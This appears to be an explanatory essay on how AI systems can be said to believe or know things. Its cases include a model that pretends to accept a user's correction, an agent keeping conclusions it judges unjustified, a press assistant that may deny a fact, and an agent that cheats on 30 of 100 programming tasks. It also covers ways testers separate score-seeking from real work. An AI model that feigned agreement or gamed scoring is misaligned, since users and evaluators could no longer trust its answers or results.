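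Ren and colleagues remark that a model which believes Paris is the capital will also use that fact in related tasks, such as giving directions to the capital from the south of France. The user could therefore test the model in the same conversation by asking for a train to the capital without naming a city. If the model recommends a train to Paris, it has probably kept its belief and only pretended to agree. If it recommends one to Lyon, the user may have changed its mind, or it may still be pretending. Asking the original question again in a new conversation would be a weaker test, because it would show only that the model usually answers "Paris".

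### Keeping a conclusion one judges unjustified

An agent can also do the opposite, accepting criticism of its reasoning but keeping its conclusion. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) imagines an agent that examines a piece of software and correctly concludes, by sound reasoning, that attackers could exploit it. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't find any particular mistake. The agent accepts that its conclusion is unjustified but still believes it. Philosophers use the term *epistemic akrasia* for believing something while also believing that one's evidence doesn't justify it.

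Agolli argues against the seemingly obvious view that such an agent should drop the conclusion, which developers could enforce with a built-in veto. Philosophers disagree about which attitude even a person should give up. Some hold that the warning removes the agent's justification, so the agent should drop the belief. Others hold that if the reasoning was sound, the agent should reject the misleading criticism instead. A third group thinks the agent can be justified in keeping both, because the software supports its conclusion and the evaluator's record supports the criticism.

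Agolli thinks the best defence of the veto is one that avoids this dispute, from the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. She argues that people do better to give up a belief whenever a reliable critic objects, since the critic is usually right. They would do better still if they gave way only when the critic was right, but they would then have to be sensitive to mistakes they had failed to notice, and she thinks people normally can't do that.

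Agolli replies that it may be possible for an artificial agent. The part that decides whether to keep a conclusion may use information that isn't available to the part that judges whether the conclusion is justified. Suppose the agent's self-assessment rejects 200 conclusions, 150 of them wrong and 50 right. The table compares the veto with two alternatives, using invented numbers. In the last two columns, each right conclusion the agent keeps adds one point, and each wrong one subtracts either one point or three.

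| What the agent does | Right conclusions kept | Wrong conclusions kept | Total if a mistake costs 1 | Total if a mistake costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all of them | 50 | 150 | −100 | −400 |
| Drops all of them (the veto) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the extra information | 40 | 15 | 25 | −5 |

When the agent loses one point for a mistake, it does best by using its extra information and keeping 55 conclusions that it judges unjustified. A developer who added a veto would remove an ability to tell right conclusions from wrong ones. When the agent loses three points for a mistake, the veto is slightly better, so having this ability doesn't guarantee that the agent should act on the conclusions it keeps.

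Agolli allows for this by not letting criticism alone eliminate a conclusion. A negative assessment can be a good reason to check the software again, qualify the report or delay acting, even if the agent has good grounds for its belief. The surgeon who reads the notes before operating is in a similar position. Agolli also warns against rewarding an agent simply because its conclusions and self-assessments agree, since it might learn to approve of whatever it concludes.

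One could object that the agent doesn't believe the conclusion, and that part of the system has merely failed to delete it. Agolli asks whether the two conflicting states belong to one agent, and holds that evidence about how such systems work can be relevant to the argument. Agolli also usefully distinguishes between information that a system contains, information it uses, and information available to its self-assessment. The information on the go-kart's unused hard drive belongs only in the first group.

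An observer could test whether the agent uses the conclusion by removing it from the agent's memory and seeing whether the agent still avoids running the software or warns other people about it. If these actions stop, the agent was relying on the conclusion, and it seems reasonable to call it a belief. If nothing changes, the conclusion was more like a stored record that the agent wasn't using. To test Agolli's further claim about hidden information, the observer would have to alter that information, as Beckmann and colleagues altered the taxi's position, and see whether the agent kept different conclusions while its criticism of them stayed the same.

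### Whose aims count

The press assistant's answer is appropriate for the politician's office, whose aims it serves, but not for the journalist, who wanted to know the poverty rate. It may or may not serve an aim of the model's own. An observer therefore has to say whose aims he has in mind before he can call the answer appropriate or inappropriate.

The aims he should choose depend on what he wants to find out. To decide whether the assistant is lying, he needs the aim that actually guides its answers, since someone trying to please the office has a reason to deny a fact she knows. To decide whether journalists should rely on it, he needs the journalists' aims. A model may therefore know the poverty rate and still be useless to journalists as a source for it.

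An agent's behaviour can likewise differ from what its tester wants. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 programming tasks. It completes 50 properly, fails 20, and gets the other 30 marked as correct by cheating. Its success rate is 50 per cent if the tester counts cheating as failure, 80 per cent if he counts it as success, and about 71 per cent if he leaves out the 30 tasks it cheated on.

Cheating can reasonably be counted as either failure or success, depending on the aim. An agent that cheats hasn't done the task the tester set, so it has failed if the aim is to get the task done. If the aim is to get a good score, it has succeeded, and it could hardly do so reliably without some information about how the scoring works. Similarly, a pupil who copies from the answer sheet shows that she knows where her teacher keeps it, but her answers aren't evidence that she knows any chemistry.

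The tester could find out what such an agent is responding to by changing the task and the scoring separately. If only the scoring changes, an agent doing the work has no reason to work differently, while one pursuing the score will look for another way to get it. If the task changes but the scoring keeps the same weakness, the agent pursuing the score can carry on as before, because its success depends on facts about the test rather than the facts the test was supposed to measure.

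An agent that cheats may still have been able to do the task honestly. It may have cheated because that was quicker, just as the pupil may know her chemistry but be lazy. Counting every such attempt as a failure could therefore underestimate the agent's ability, while counting it as a success could greatly overestimate it. To measure that ability, the tester has to prevent the cheating and let the agent try again.

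### Saying that a robot "knew"

People who aren't researchers seem quite willing to say that machines know things. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave each of 513 Americans one of 12 versions of a short story about a potato farm, where Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company, or an AI robot that could make its own decisions. Participants read either that Jarvis knew about the pollution or that Jarvis didn't. They also read either that many people fell seriously ill or that rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed.

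Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater. They agreed when the story stated that he knew, and whether he was a person, a company or a robot made no significant difference overall.

Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might be speaking loosely about the robot, as someone might say that a thermostat "knows" the room is cold. So they asked participants to rate four descriptions, shown together on one screen: that Jarvis knew, "knew" in quotation marks, had information, and was aware. Participants who meant only that the robot contained the information could have rejected "knew" and accepted "had information", but they didn't distinguish between the robot and the others in this way.

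The outcome may have affected participants' answers a little. When the robot had knowingly caused illness, they were less inclined to say that it knew than they were with the human employee. They also blamed the robot less than the employee or the company when people fell ill, and they blamed the robot that knew about the pollution less when it caused illness than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that serious harm makes people look for a human to hold responsible. The difference in whether participants said the agent knew is much less certain than the difference in blame, because the main analysis found no significant effect of outcome on knowledge, alone or in combination with the type of agent.

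The experiment shows that people accept the word "knew" for a robot when the story has already described it as knowing something, but not what behaviour would lead them to use the word on their own. To find that out, one could write a story in which a robot gives its owner the correct pollution figures and tells the neighbours that the water is clean, leave out any mention of what the robot knows, and then ask the same questions.
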